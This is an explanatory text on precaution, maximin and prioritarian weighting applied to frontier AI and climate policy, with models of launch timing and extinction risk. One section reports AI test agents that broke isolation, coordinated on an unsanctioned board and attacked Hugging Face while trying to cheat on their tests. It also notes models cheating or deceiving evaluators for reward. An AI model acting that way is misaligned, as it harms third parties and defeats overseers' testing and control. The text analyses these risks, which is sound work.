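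Sunstein uses two cases to show why such bounds matter. Suppose a use of AI has costs of $500 million and benefits somewhere between $600 million and $500 billion. A ban would be a mistake wherever in that range the benefits fall. Now suppose the costs could be anything from zero to $900 billion or even human extinction, and the benefits anything from zero to $2 trillion. Comparing the two ranges no longer helps decide whether to ban it. He suggests that maximin might be appealing here, but warns that it causes serious problems if avoiding the worst case also eliminates large benefits or possible "miracles".

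### How much growth is worth a risk of extinction?

The economist Charles Jones studied this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises the paper, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on the curvature of utility, meaning how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

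A simplified calculation shows why. Let consumption start at 1 and grow at a yearly rate *g* while the AI runs, and let *δ* be the yearly extinction risk. After *T* years the society has survived with probability e^(−*δT*) and has consumption *c* = e^(*gT*). It chooses *T* to maximise

e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*),

where *u*(*c*) is the utility of being alive with consumption *c*. The best time to stop is when

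*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/*δ*.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from further growth. Suppose growth is 10% a year, the extinction risk is 1% a year, and a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption.

| Curvature of utility | Years the AI runs | Final consumption | Total extinction risk |
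|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times the start | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times the start | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times the start | 2.4% |

With a curvature of 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, so people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With a curvature of 2 or 3, they soon have enough consumption and stop the AI. If the yearly risk of extinction were above about 1.7%, they would not start the AI at any of these curvatures.

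If utility is highly curved, people who already live well care little about becoming richer, which is close to what Rawls's gains condition describes. The condition is much harder to meet if AI also saves lives, because extra years of life remain valuable even to rich people. Jones found that allowing for lives saved greatly increases the total risk that a planner would accept.

### Bostrom's case for risky surgery

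Bostrom's argument depends on those extra years. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

His simplest model considers only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that launching it kills everyone immediately. Launching then increases life expectancy if

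(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%.

The model counts only the average number of years, so its 97% figure is not an acceptable level of risk. Bostrom says the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of people killed. The same arithmetic would then favour a technology certain to kill 96% of humanity if the other 4% lived for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. He also acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

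Launching now or never are not the only choices, so Bostrom also models how long to wait while safety research reduces the danger. Let *p*₀ be the initial risk and *r* the continuous rate at which it falls. People die at a yearly rate of *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The wait that maximises life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

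or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The formula gives the following delays.

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

A long wait achieves little if safety research is very slow and is unnecessary if it is very fast. In the model, people should launch roughly when another year of research would reduce their risk of dying in a catastrophe by no more than their risk of dying from other causes that year. If the danger falls by 10% a year, the chance of extinction at that point is still 19%.

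The model probably overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of eight billion people. With 0.8% in the formula, people would wait until the risk had fallen to about 6%. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so a more realistic threshold is between 6% and 19%.

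Bostrom's more elaborate models reduce the value of distant or additional years, which usually lengthens the wait. He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study a finished system instead of its predecessors. He therefore favours an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

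The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects this conclusion. In *full speed ahead*, he calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the paper's online discussion, another critic objected that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and that people would still quote it as support for going faster. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the paper's viewpoint as the whole truth, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view.

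The biggest omission from Bostrom's 2026 figures is future generations. Extinction would prevent them from existing, whereas a delay would only postpone the benefits to them. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, counting future generations, even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely. His 2026 figures therefore show what might be prudent for people alive today, and only if superintelligence would extend their lives as much as he assumes.

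### Does a delay give up only part of the gains?

Supporters of restriction can reply that most people would still receive the benefits after a delay. At current rates, about 310 million people would die during a five-year delay, or about 4% of those alive today. The other 96% might reasonably not mind much if they got a very long life five years later, especially if the delay made them much more likely to get it.

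The 4%, however, could lose everything that superintelligence had to offer because of the delay, and an average across the population does not show that total loss. How much their claims should count depends partly on who is worst off. The figure of 310 million is close to an upper limit, because it is based on the assumption that superintelligence would have saved almost everyone who died.

Someone might also deny that the extra centuries matter. Bostrom discusses a "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond it. Someone with this view could care little about a 1,400-year life, which would make the gains condition easier to meet. Bostrom thinks the view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one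 month of a remaining year for excellent health. This shows that old people value staying alive, but it is little evidence of how much anyone would value a thousandth year.

The reply also works only if the delay ends. Bostrom fears that governments might repeatedly extend a temporary moratorium until it became permanent. Those in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades, even as older people died. A pause planned for a fixed period would then do as much harm as a ban.

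### Is an AI catastrophe a realistic threat?

Gardiner's principle covers only realistic threats. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives a short argument for counting advanced AI as one. Evolution is unlikely to have brought human intelligence to the highest possible level, and thinking does not seem to require a biological brain, so machines could become much more capable than people, possibly soon. Unless developers manage to give them suitable goals, the machines may end up with very different ones, and almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources.

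The argument shows that a catastrophe is possible, but recent incidents are better evidence that such behaviour can arise by accident. In July 2026, some of the AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they had coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 joined the attack. The attack was part of their effort to learn how to cheat on their cybersecurity tests.

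Christiano thinks the episode went almost as an attempted takeover would, except mainly that the agents did not see humans as obstacles or aim to seize control. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation, as writing that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Breakthrough Journal finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. A catastrophe does not require volition in any deep sense, so this disagreement matters less than whether developers can reliably stop such behaviour.

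The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited METR's investigation to one week, although the agents were active for two months. The incident was not isolated, since METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

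AI partly meets Shue's test for climate threats, which requires a known mechanism and accumulating conditions. Christiano argues that training rewards models for high scores, which they increasingly pursue by cheating and deception, and the models are rapidly becoming more capable. Scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air, but nobody has a comparable measure of how close an AI system is to being able to take over. The threat is realistic enough to meet Gardiner's standard, though the evidence is much stronger for serious loss of control than for extinction.

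### How much extinction risk is tolerable?

Häggström begins with a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, with a 1% chance of killing the passenger and the passenger's two closest family members. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this offer to a company's decision to release a powerful new AI system. The system's benefits are far greater than five minutes saved, but the company is risking eight billion lives without a reliable estimate of the probability of disaster and without asking the people at risk.

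Häggström accepts some nonzero risk, since even crossing a street has some minute chance of leading to a global catastrophe, and nobody should worry about a probability of 10⁻³⁰. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people is harder to dismiss, because it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is a lot for a single product. He takes this calculation seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

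The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and puts his own at 2%. If the risk were lower than that, he would not consider it reason enough to halt AI development. He reasons that AI might save humanity from other threats that could destroy it. Häggström doesn't name a figure for himself, but he thinks the actual risk is well into double digits and far above anything he would accept. He thinks developers should have to show beforehand that the risk is small.

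*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) also weighs the danger of launching advanced AI against the other dangers that build up while people wait. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. He found that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more risk, which is a reason not to leave the decision to a small group who expect to benefit.

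Aaronson's 2% is meant to cover AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it to each release separately, which would repeat the problem that Thoma and Vredenburgh describe. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. To keep the total risk of those releases at 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, which is too small for any existing test to measure.

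The bioethical rule of informed consent doesn't transfer easily to decisions about frontier AI. If everyone had a veto, hardly any large project could go ahead, but without a veto people cannot opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He sees no such elections at present. The same standard should apply to a long ban, since people who might have lived longer with advanced AI have not agreed to give up that chance either. Approval by an accountable government at least comes closer to consent than a company's own decision.

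### What could go wrong with restriction?

Approval before release is only as reliable as the evidence supporting it. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover everything a system may encounter in use, and that tests fail if the system can deceive the people running them. Bostrom's model of testing is more optimistic, but the tests in it are still imperfect. A system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe passes a test 90% of the time, and one with a 20% chance passes 80% of the time. Such tests can identify terrible systems but can't reliably distinguish between these two. They are still worth having if regulators are willing to act on the results.

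Delaying a release can also have benefits, with moderate drawbacks. Amodei says Anthropic had its powerful Mythos-class models in February but withheld them from the general public until June, when it had better safeguards. Meanwhile, selected partners used them to strengthen their computer security. He thinks the company probably gave up a significant part of its several-month lead.

A single company can't slow down for long without risking that a less careful competitor launches first. Bostrom thinks a leading developer could usefully devote its lead to extra precautions, but the leaders are at most a few months ahead. Restraint by one country could likewise shift research to less cooperative states or, if the rules exempt national security, to military programmes with less public oversight.

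A pause may also create risks. If computer chips and algorithms keep improving while developers hold back, AI may advance explosively when the pause ends, and people will have had less experience with weaker systems. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless in hindsight and make people less willing to accept another when one is needed. During a pause, the world also remains exposed to diseases, wars and engineered pandemics that more advanced AI might have helped to prevent.

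A global ban avoids some of these problems only if countries can enforce it. Bostrom worries that the surveillance and control needed for enforcement could push the world towards totalitarianism, and that accusations of cheating could start a war. These dangers are speculative, and he gives no probabilities for them. But someone who applies maximin to AI can't ignore them while giving full weight to speculative disasters caused by AI. Maximin also gives no reason to prefer a ban that a secret programme could evade, because the worst outcome is the same with or without the ban.

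### How the options compare

| Option | What people give up | How an AI catastrophe could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Nothing now | A company releases or loses control of a dangerous system |
| Require approval | Usually months of access, longer for systems that fail | Tests miss the danger, or it arises before release |
| Slow down | Some benefits arrive later | Safety research does not keep up, or rivals overtake |
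| Pause for a fixed time | All new benefits for that period, perhaps including millions of lives a year | Development resumes before it is safe |
| Ban | Nearly all the benefits of superintelligence | Someone evades the ban |

The probability condition largely holds for superintelligence, since probability estimates are "extremely insecure" and may stay that way until such a system exists. It holds less well for existing models, whose limited abilities give evaluators some reason to call the risk low.

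The gains condition fails for a ban unless superintelligence would do much less good than its supporters expect, or people care little about living longer. It also fails for a pause long enough that many people would die waiting for treatments. Approval meets the condition best, followed by a modest slowdown or a short pause just before deployment, because most people would lose little by getting the benefits somewhat later.

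Continuing to develop frontier AI clearly has possible outcomes that people can hardly accept. But maximin does not establish the case for any of the restrictions, because none guarantees the satisfactory minimum that Rawls's argument needs. The milder ones require little sacrifice but leave the worst outcome possible. A ban might remove that outcome, but only by giving up gains that people have good reason to want. The best case for requiring approval, and for slowing down or pausing briefly when tests reveal danger, is that these measures could make a catastrophe substantially less likely while requiring sacrifices that most people can bear.

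## How does prioritarian weighting justify precaution under risk?

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Climate Change Policy?*, Bognar (2011) argues that a principle familiar from prioritarianism can capture the precautionary approach, which the United Nations' climate convention urges but does not define.

Because a catastrophe would reduce people to the lowest levels of well-being, prioritarian weighting might give a society reason to take a precaution even if it sacrifices more well-being than it is expected to save. But if everyone shares the risk, this reasoning works only on some versions of prioritarianism.

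### The prioritarian formula

Utilitarians rank outcomes by adding up everyone's well-being. Prioritarians first convert each person's well-being *v* into a moral value *g*(*v*), and then add up those values:

*g*(*v*₁) + *g*(*v*₂) + … + *g*(*v*ₙ).

The function *g* is increasing, so a benefit to anyone makes the outcome better. It is also concave, which means that its graph gets flatter as it rises, so a unit of well-being adds less moral value the better off its recipient is. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, favour a version that economists call the Atkinson form:

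*g*(*v*) = *v*^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or log *v* when γ = 1.

The priority parameter γ (gamma) sets how much priority the formula gives to the worse off. If one person is *K* times as well off as another, a small benefit matters *K*^γ times as much when it goes to the worse-off person. In the restrict-or-proceed example, 40 is eight times 5, so a small benefit to someone at 5 matters about 2.8 times as much as the same benefit to someone at 40 if γ is 0.5, 8 times as much if γ is 1, and 64 times if γ is 2. When γ is 0, the formula is utilitarian. As γ grows without limit, the formula approaches leximin, a version of maximin that breaks ties between the worst off by comparing the next worst off, and so on.

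Choosing γ is an ethical judgement, which Adler and Treich suggest making with the help of thought experiments. Nobody can infer γ from people's attitudes to risk. An extra $1,000 usually does less for a rich person's well-being than for a poor person's, and utilitarians already take that into account. The curvature of utility in Jones's model of AI and growth measures only this effect, whereas γ applies to well-being itself.

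The formula assumes that only people's well-being matters, so it leaves out considerations such as rights and consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that this assumption is controversial, though utilitarians make it too.

### Why the zero point matters

It makes no sense to say that 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Well-being raises the same problem. This matters for prioritarians because the Atkinson form depends on ratios, and adding 20 to every number changes those ratios. For example, 5 and 40 become 25 and 60, which have a different ratio. Utilitarians can ignore the problem because adding 20 to every number leaves the differences between options unchanged.

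Moving the zero point changes how likely the catastrophe must be for Restrict to be the better choice. The following thresholds come from applying the weights to the well-being people end up with.

| Zero point | Well-being in the catastrophe, under Restrict, and if benign | Threshold, γ = 1 | Threshold, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units higher | 1, 36, 96 | 21% | 1.8% |
| As in the example | 5, 40, 100 | 31% | 7.9% |
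| 20 units lower | 25, 60, 120 | 44% | 26% |

The utilitarian threshold is 63% in every row. The differences between the prioritarian thresholds are large, and no fact about the technology explains them.

The moral weight of a small benefit to a person grows without limit as their well-being approaches zero, whatever the value of γ. If γ is 1 or more, the total loss from falling to zero is also infinite. Someone who placed the catastrophe exactly at zero would then choose Restrict at any probability, however small, as maximin recommends. If γ is 0.5, the total loss is finite and the threshold is about 39%.

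The Atkinson form also does not work for lives below zero. Adler and Treich therefore suggest putting zero at or below the worst life in any outcome under consideration, which might mean the lowest consumption on which a person can survive. They accept that this is debatable. If the possible outcomes include lives of torment, zero has to be very low, and the formula then gives much less priority to people who are merely destitute.

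### Applying priority after or before averaging

Suppose a policy might lead to several outcomes, or states, and state *s* has probability *p*ₛ. Ex post prioritarianism applies *g* to the well-being each person ends up with in each state, adds up the results, and then averages over the states:

Σₛ *p*ₛ Σᵢ *g*(*v*ᵢₛ).

Ex ante prioritarianism averages first. It works out each person's expected well-being, applies *g* to that, and adds up the results:

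Σᵢ *g*(Σₛ *p*ₛ*v*ᵢₛ).

Everyone fares alike in the restrict-or-proceed example, so it is enough to compare the options for one person. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, the ex post value of Proceed is (1 − *p*) × *g*(100) + *p* × *g*(5), and the value of Restrict is *g*(40). They are equal when

*p* = [*g*(100) − *g*(40)] / [*g*(100) − *g*(5)].

If γ is 2, then *g*(*v*) = −1/*v*, and the threshold is 0.015/0.19, or about 7.9%.

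On the ex ante form, each person's expected well-being under Proceed is 100 − 95*p*, so we compare *g*(100 − 95*p*) with *g*(40). Because *g* always rises with well-being, Proceed is better whenever 100 − 95*p* is greater than 40. The threshold is therefore 63%, the same as for a utilitarian.

| γ | Ex post threshold | Ex ante threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 63% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 63% |
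| 1 | 31% | 63% |
| 2 | 8% | 63% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 63% |
| 10 | about 1 in 134 million | 63% |

Of these two forms, only ex post prioritarianism adds caution about a risk that everyone shares equally. The ex ante form favours people whose prospects are worse than others', and here everyone's are the same.

The ex post thresholds match Arrow's formula for risk aversion, with his *a* equal to γ − 1. So for a shared risk, ex post prioritarians make the same choices as a utilitarian would if everyone were averse to gambling with their own well-being.

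### How this differs from maximin

Ex post prioritarianism avoids some of maximin's worst results. Maximin requires choosing Restrict even if the catastrophe would leave people at 39, only one unit worse off than under Restrict. With γ at 2, ex post prioritarianism would require this only if the chance of catastrophe were above about 96%.

Prioritarian weighting can also justify precautions that make a disaster less likely without ruling it out, such as the emissions limits in Buchak's model and the approval of AI systems before release. Suppose Restrict leaves a 1% chance of falling to 5, while Proceed carries a 10% chance. Maximin ranks them equally because their worst outcomes are the same. Prioritarian weighting with γ at 2 ranks Restrict higher, since Restrict is as good as having 37.4 for certain and Proceed is as good as having 34.5 for certain.

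Larger gains raise the threshold by an amount that depends heavily on γ. If the benign outcome is worth 1,000 instead of 100, the utilitarian threshold rises to 96%. With γ at 1, the threshold rises from 31% to 61%, but with γ at 2 it rises only from 8% to 12%, and it never exceeds 12.5% however good the benign outcome becomes. A strong enough priority has a similar effect to Rawls's gains condition, because it gives little moral weight to gains high on the scale, even when people want them very much. Supporters of advanced AI who hope for centuries of extra life could reasonably object to this.

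### Choosing against everyone's expected interests

If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and γ is 2, ex post prioritarianism favours Restrict. Yet each person's expected well-being, including that of whoever would be worst off, is 90.5 under Proceed and only 40 under Restrict.

This violates the ex ante Pareto principle, under which one option is better than another if it gives every person higher expected well-being. Parfit credits Rabinowicz's *Prioritarianism and Uncertainty* (2001) with first pointing out the conflict. Rabinowicz saw "a striking divergence between prudence and prioritarian morality" but did not count it against the priority view.

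The objection assumes that a gamble with higher expected well-being is better for the person who takes it. Someone who thinks it prudent to be cautious about well-being itself could deny that Proceed is better for each person. But the case for precaution would then come from people's own interests, and priority to the worse off would add nothing to it.

Parfit (2012) instead rejects the ex ante Pareto principle. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, he imagines two strangers, Tom and Ted, only one of whom we can help. If Tom is very badly off and Ted very well off, we should give Tom a benefit of 10 rather than Ted a benefit of 11. Suppose we know that one of them is badly off but not which one. Helping the person who is badly off gives both of them slightly lower expected well-being than helping the other would, since each is equally likely to be in either position. Parfit thinks we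 should still help the person who is badly off, because our ignorance of that person's name can't matter morally.

He then ties their fortunes together, so that they are either both badly off or both well off.

| What we do | Both badly off (50%) | Both well off (50%) | Expected well-being of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help them if they are badly off | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Help them if they are well off | 10 | 91 | 50.5 |

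Parfit again prefers to help them if they are badly off. The choice between restricting and proceeding resembles this version, because everyone shares the same fate. The argument is weaker here than when one of the two is certain to be badly off, because then we know that someone badly off will lose if we choose the larger benefit. When their fortunes are tied, quite possibly neither is badly off, and then our caution makes both worse off.

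The case of Tom and Ted also supports only weak prioritarian weighting. Each gives up half a unit of expected well-being out of about 50, and a γ of 0.1 is enough to justify that. The same γ lowers the threshold in restrict-or-proceed only from 63% to 60%. Someone could agree with Parfit about Tom and Ted and still find it absurd to give up more than 50 units of expected well-being out of 90.5.

Parfit has another argument against the ex ante Pareto principle. He argues that asking what would be expectably better for everyone is like asking what self-interested people would choose behind Harsanyi's veil, with an equal chance of being anyone. The question excludes any impartial reason to help the worse off, so he thinks it is biased towards utilitarianism. This explains why a prioritarian need not accept the principle for Tom and Ted when only one of them can be badly off. It is less clear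 why impartiality should matter when no one's interests conflict.

### Is a shared catastrophe like a risk to one person?

Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009), argue against the priority view by considering one person in isolation. According to Algander and Reisner's summary in *Prioritarianism and Single-Person Cases* (2016), Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept that it can be right to favour the worse off at the expense of total expected well-being when several people are involved, but hold that it is always permissible to maximise a person's expected well-being when only that person is involved.

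On their view, a possible gain can compensate a person for a possible loss only if both are that person's own. If we take a favourable gamble for Tom and it fails, we can explain to him that it was in his interest. We couldn't tell him that if only Ted had stood to gain.

Parfit reports that Otsuka and Voorhoeve would also apply the test to a world in which everyone shares the same fate, so nobody can be better off than anyone else. Restrict-or-proceed is such a case. If the society proceeds and the catastrophe comes, it can tell each victim that the gamble more than doubled their expected well-being. Their argument therefore directly challenges ex post prioritarian precaution, even when billions of people are at risk.

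In reply, Parfit imagines that everyone will either suffer greatly or be very happy, with equal probability. We can prepare either to relieve some of the suffering, if it comes, or to add a slightly greater benefit to the happiness. He thinks we should prepare to relieve the suffering, even though no inequality is at stake. Voorhoeve answers that there may be a special reason to relieve suffering that has nothing to do with how well off people are. Parfit responds with the example of a climber who is in pain from the freezing wind on a summit but is still better off than a comfortable person, because of the view and the sense of achievement. Relieving the climber's pain does not seem more important than giving the other person a slightly greater benefit, so Parfit thinks that how badly off people are overall also matters.

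Parfit also compares two hells. In one, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In the other, a billion people each suffer for one minute. He is sure that the first is worse, although the total suffering is greater in the second, at about 1,900 years against 1,500. Priority to the worse off can explain his judgement, but a concern for equality can't, because everyone within each hell is equally badly off. The comparison supports giving priority, but it involves no risk, so it doesn't help decide between the ex post and ex ante forms.

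Parfit's medical example is more useful for policy. Doctors must choose a treatment for Dick, whose condition may be severe or mild. If Dick is unconscious and they don't know what he would want, Parfit thinks they should be more cautious on his behalf than Dick might reasonably be for himself. If Dick is awake and prefers the riskier treatment, they should respect his choice, even though the cautious one would make the outcome expectably better. By analogy, a government has a stronger case for ex post caution when it acts for young children and future generations, whom it can't ask. The case is weaker when the people at risk are informed adults who nearly all want to proceed.

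Otsuka and Voorhoeve's other objection compares cases involving one person with cases involving two. Suppose a treatment gives Jack equal chances of living to 60 or 90, when he could have been sure of living to 70. Doctors might reasonably choose it for him. It seems harder to justify a treatment that gives Jack the risk of dying at 60 and Jill the chance of living to 90, when both could have been sure of living to 70. Parfit answers that prioritarians can also give weight to people whose prospects are poor. Jack's life expectancy is 75 if he alone faces the gamble, but only 65 if Jill gets the chance of gain.

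Parfit's answer combines the ex post and ex ante forms of prioritarianism. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, argues that weighted averages of the two also combine their drawbacks, and Parfit's looser mixture may have the same problem. The combination gives no extra reason for caution about a shared catastrophe, because everyone's prospects are equally good.

### Faults of the ex ante form

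Ex ante prioritarianism respects everyone's expected interests, but it can recommend a policy that prioritarians know will turn out worse. Adler and Treich give the following example, in which a coin toss decides between two states.

| Policy | Heads: Ann, Bob | Tails: Ann, Bob | Expected: Ann, Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 80 | 60, 40 | 40, 60 |
| B | 10, 90 | 80, 20 | 45, 55 |

Total well-being is 100 in every outcome. Whichever way the coin lands, policy A is better for the worse-off person, so every prioritarian would choose it after the toss. Before the toss, ex ante prioritarianism favours policy B, because Ann's and Bob's expected levels of well-being are closer under B.

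Fleurbaey explains why the ex ante form is hard to defend. He imagines an adviser who shares our values and already knows how the coin will land. The adviser would recommend policy A in either case, and since we know this in advance, it would be strange to choose B. He also imagines a change in the climate that will harm either the tropics or the far north and south while benefiting the other. Both results are much worse than no change, but the ex ante form treats the change as harmless if nobody's expected well-being falls.

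The ex ante form also leads people to abandon their own plans. Suppose that after a coin toss, a planner must choose between giving Ann and Bob 50 each and giving 80 to the winner and 30 to the loser. Before the toss, the unequal plan gives each of them an expected 55, so an ex ante prioritarian prefers it to 50 each. After the toss, no uncertainty remains, and with γ = 1 the planner prefers the equal split and predictably switches to it. Both Ann and Bob would have had better prospects if the planner could have stuck to the unequal plan.

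Alexandrie (2023), in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, notes that the ex ante form therefore violates the Pareto principle when the principle applies to whole plans. This weakens its main advantage over the ex post form, though the advantage remains in a single choice, such as whether to restrict or proceed.

### Fleurbaey's alternative

The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out an odd consequence of the ex post form. As Alexandrie describes his example, one option leaves two people both at 4 or both at 100, with equal probability. The other leaves them at 36 and 49 for certain. The gamble keeps the two people equal and gives each an expected 52, but an ex post prioritarian with γ at 0.5 prefers the unequal option. Alexandrie explains that the function *g* gives extra weight both to people who are worse off within an outcome and to outcomes in which people are worse off.

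According to Alexandrie, Adler and Holtug reply in *Prioritarianism* (2019) that prioritarians never cared about equality for its own sake, so the example should trouble them no more than any other violation of ex ante Pareto. Alexandrie finds this unsatisfying because many people adopted prioritarianism to explain why they preferred more equal distributions.

Fleurbaey proposes a rule that keeps the concern for worse-off people without the extra aversion to shared risk. For each outcome, it finds the level of well-being that would be just as good if everybody had it:

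*g*⁻¹[(1/*n*) Σᵢ *g*(*v*ᵢ)].

The rule then averages these levels, weighted by their probabilities. If everyone ends up at 5, the equivalent level is 5. If half end up at 100 and half at 5, it is about 9.5 when γ is 2, far below the average of 52.5. In Ord's example, the gamble is worth 52 and the unequal option about 42, so the rule chooses the gamble.

Changing who suffers the catastrophe shows how the rules differ. In the table below, anyone who escapes it stays at 100, and γ is 2 for all the prioritarian rules. Each figure is the chance of catastrophe above which Restrict is better.

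| Rule | Everyone falls to 5 | A known half falls to 5 | A random half falls to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 63% | Restrict is never better | Restrict is never better |
| Ex ante | 63% | 79% | Restrict is never better |
| Ex post | 8% | 16% | 16% |
| Fleurbaey | 63% | 66% | 66% |

Fleurbaey's rule therefore supports extra precaution against a disaster that would harm some people and spare others, but not against one that would harm everyone equally. He argues that a population whose members all share the same fate is like one person taking a risk, so there is no reason to override what is best for its members in expectation. He suspects that people who still feel a universal catastrophe calls for special caution are thinking of the danger to later generations, who should already be counted.

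Fleurbaey's rule has its own drawback, which is that the right choice can depend on people it does not affect. Suppose that for every living person in restrict-or-proceed there was once another who lived at level 10 and is now dead. The society can neither help nor harm the dead, but if they are counted in the population, Fleurbaey's threshold with γ at 2 drops from 63% to about 19%. People no longer all share the same fate, because the catastrophe would put the living below the dead and the benign outcome would put them far above. The ordinary ex post threshold stays at 8%. Fleurbaey recognises the general problem, which others have described as having to consider the "utility of the dead".

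Philosophers disagree about whether his rule is a kind of prioritarianism. David McCarthy's definition, which Alexandrie discusses, makes extra caution about shared risks part of prioritarianism. Alexandrie prefers the usual definition, which covers only outcomes without risk, and notes that Parfit did not mention risk in the work that introduced the priority view. On the usual definition, someone can consistently give priority to the worse off and still use the utilitarian threshold for a catastrophe that everyone would share equally. Justifying the low thresholds requires a further argument for the ex post form.

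### What this justification needs to know

Unlike maximin, all these rules use probabilities. Adler and Treich discuss only cases where the decision-maker can assign each outcome a single probability.

A range of probabilities may still be enough to choose a policy. If the chance of catastrophe lies between 1% and 10%, a utilitarian chooses Proceed, and so does an ex post prioritarian with γ at 1. With γ at 4, the threshold is about 0.18%, so Restrict is better across the whole range. With γ at 2, the threshold of 7.9% falls inside the range, so the society would need a better estimate than a utilitarian would. People who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about precaution because they disagree about γ.

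Gardiner's principle requires only that a threat be realistic, which might mean more likely than one in a million. An ex post prioritarian could choose Restrict on that information alone if γ were 8, because the threshold would be about one in two million. But a small benefit to someone at 5 would then matter about 17 million times as much as the same benefit to someone at 40.

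## Does prioritarian weighting call for stricter climate policy?

Cutting emissions costs people today and mostly protects people who will live later. Giving priority to the worse off strengthens the case for cuts only if those later people are worse off than people today. Climate economists usually assume that people will keep getting richer, which would make the people who pay worse off than the people they protect.

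### Growth favours the present

The social cost of carbon is the loss of consumption today that would be as bad as the harm from one extra ton of carbon dioxide. A higher social cost of carbon can justify more expensive emissions cuts. The social discount rate is the yearly return a project must earn to make it worth giving up consumption now for benefits later. Most climate damage is decades away, so a higher discount rate lowers the social cost of carbon.

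Many economists also discount future well-being itself, so that people count for less simply because they are born later. At 1% a year, someone living a century from now counts for 37% as much as someone living today. Adler and Treich reject this as a breach of impartiality. They compare prioritarians with "undiscounted" utilitarians, who weigh everyone's well-being equally regardless of when they live.

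Let *k* be the yearly growth of consumption per person, and α the curvature of utility (how fast extra consumption loses value). The undiscounted utilitarian rate is then about α*k*. If *c* is present consumption and *c*₀ is the consumption of someone at the zero point of well-being, Adler and Treich's prioritarian rate is about

*k* × [α + γ(1 − α) / (1 − (*c*/*c*₀)^(α−1))].

When α is 1, this becomes *k* × [1 + γ / ln(*c*/*c*₀)]. Suppose each person now consumes $10,000 a year, the zero point is $500, γ is 1, and consumption grows by 2% a year. The utilitarian rate is 2% and the prioritarian rate is about 2.7%. Raising the zero point to $5,000 increases the prioritarian rate to about 4.9%, because people today are then much closer to the level where priority becomes infinite.

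The formula is accurate only over short periods, so the table below gives exact figures for a century. Each figure is the most that people should give up today to prevent a loss of $1,000 in 100 years, with the matching discount rate in brackets.

| Consumption per person | Level in 100 years | Undiscounted utilitarian | Prioritarian, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2% a year | $72,400 | $138 (2.0%) | $83 (2.5%) |
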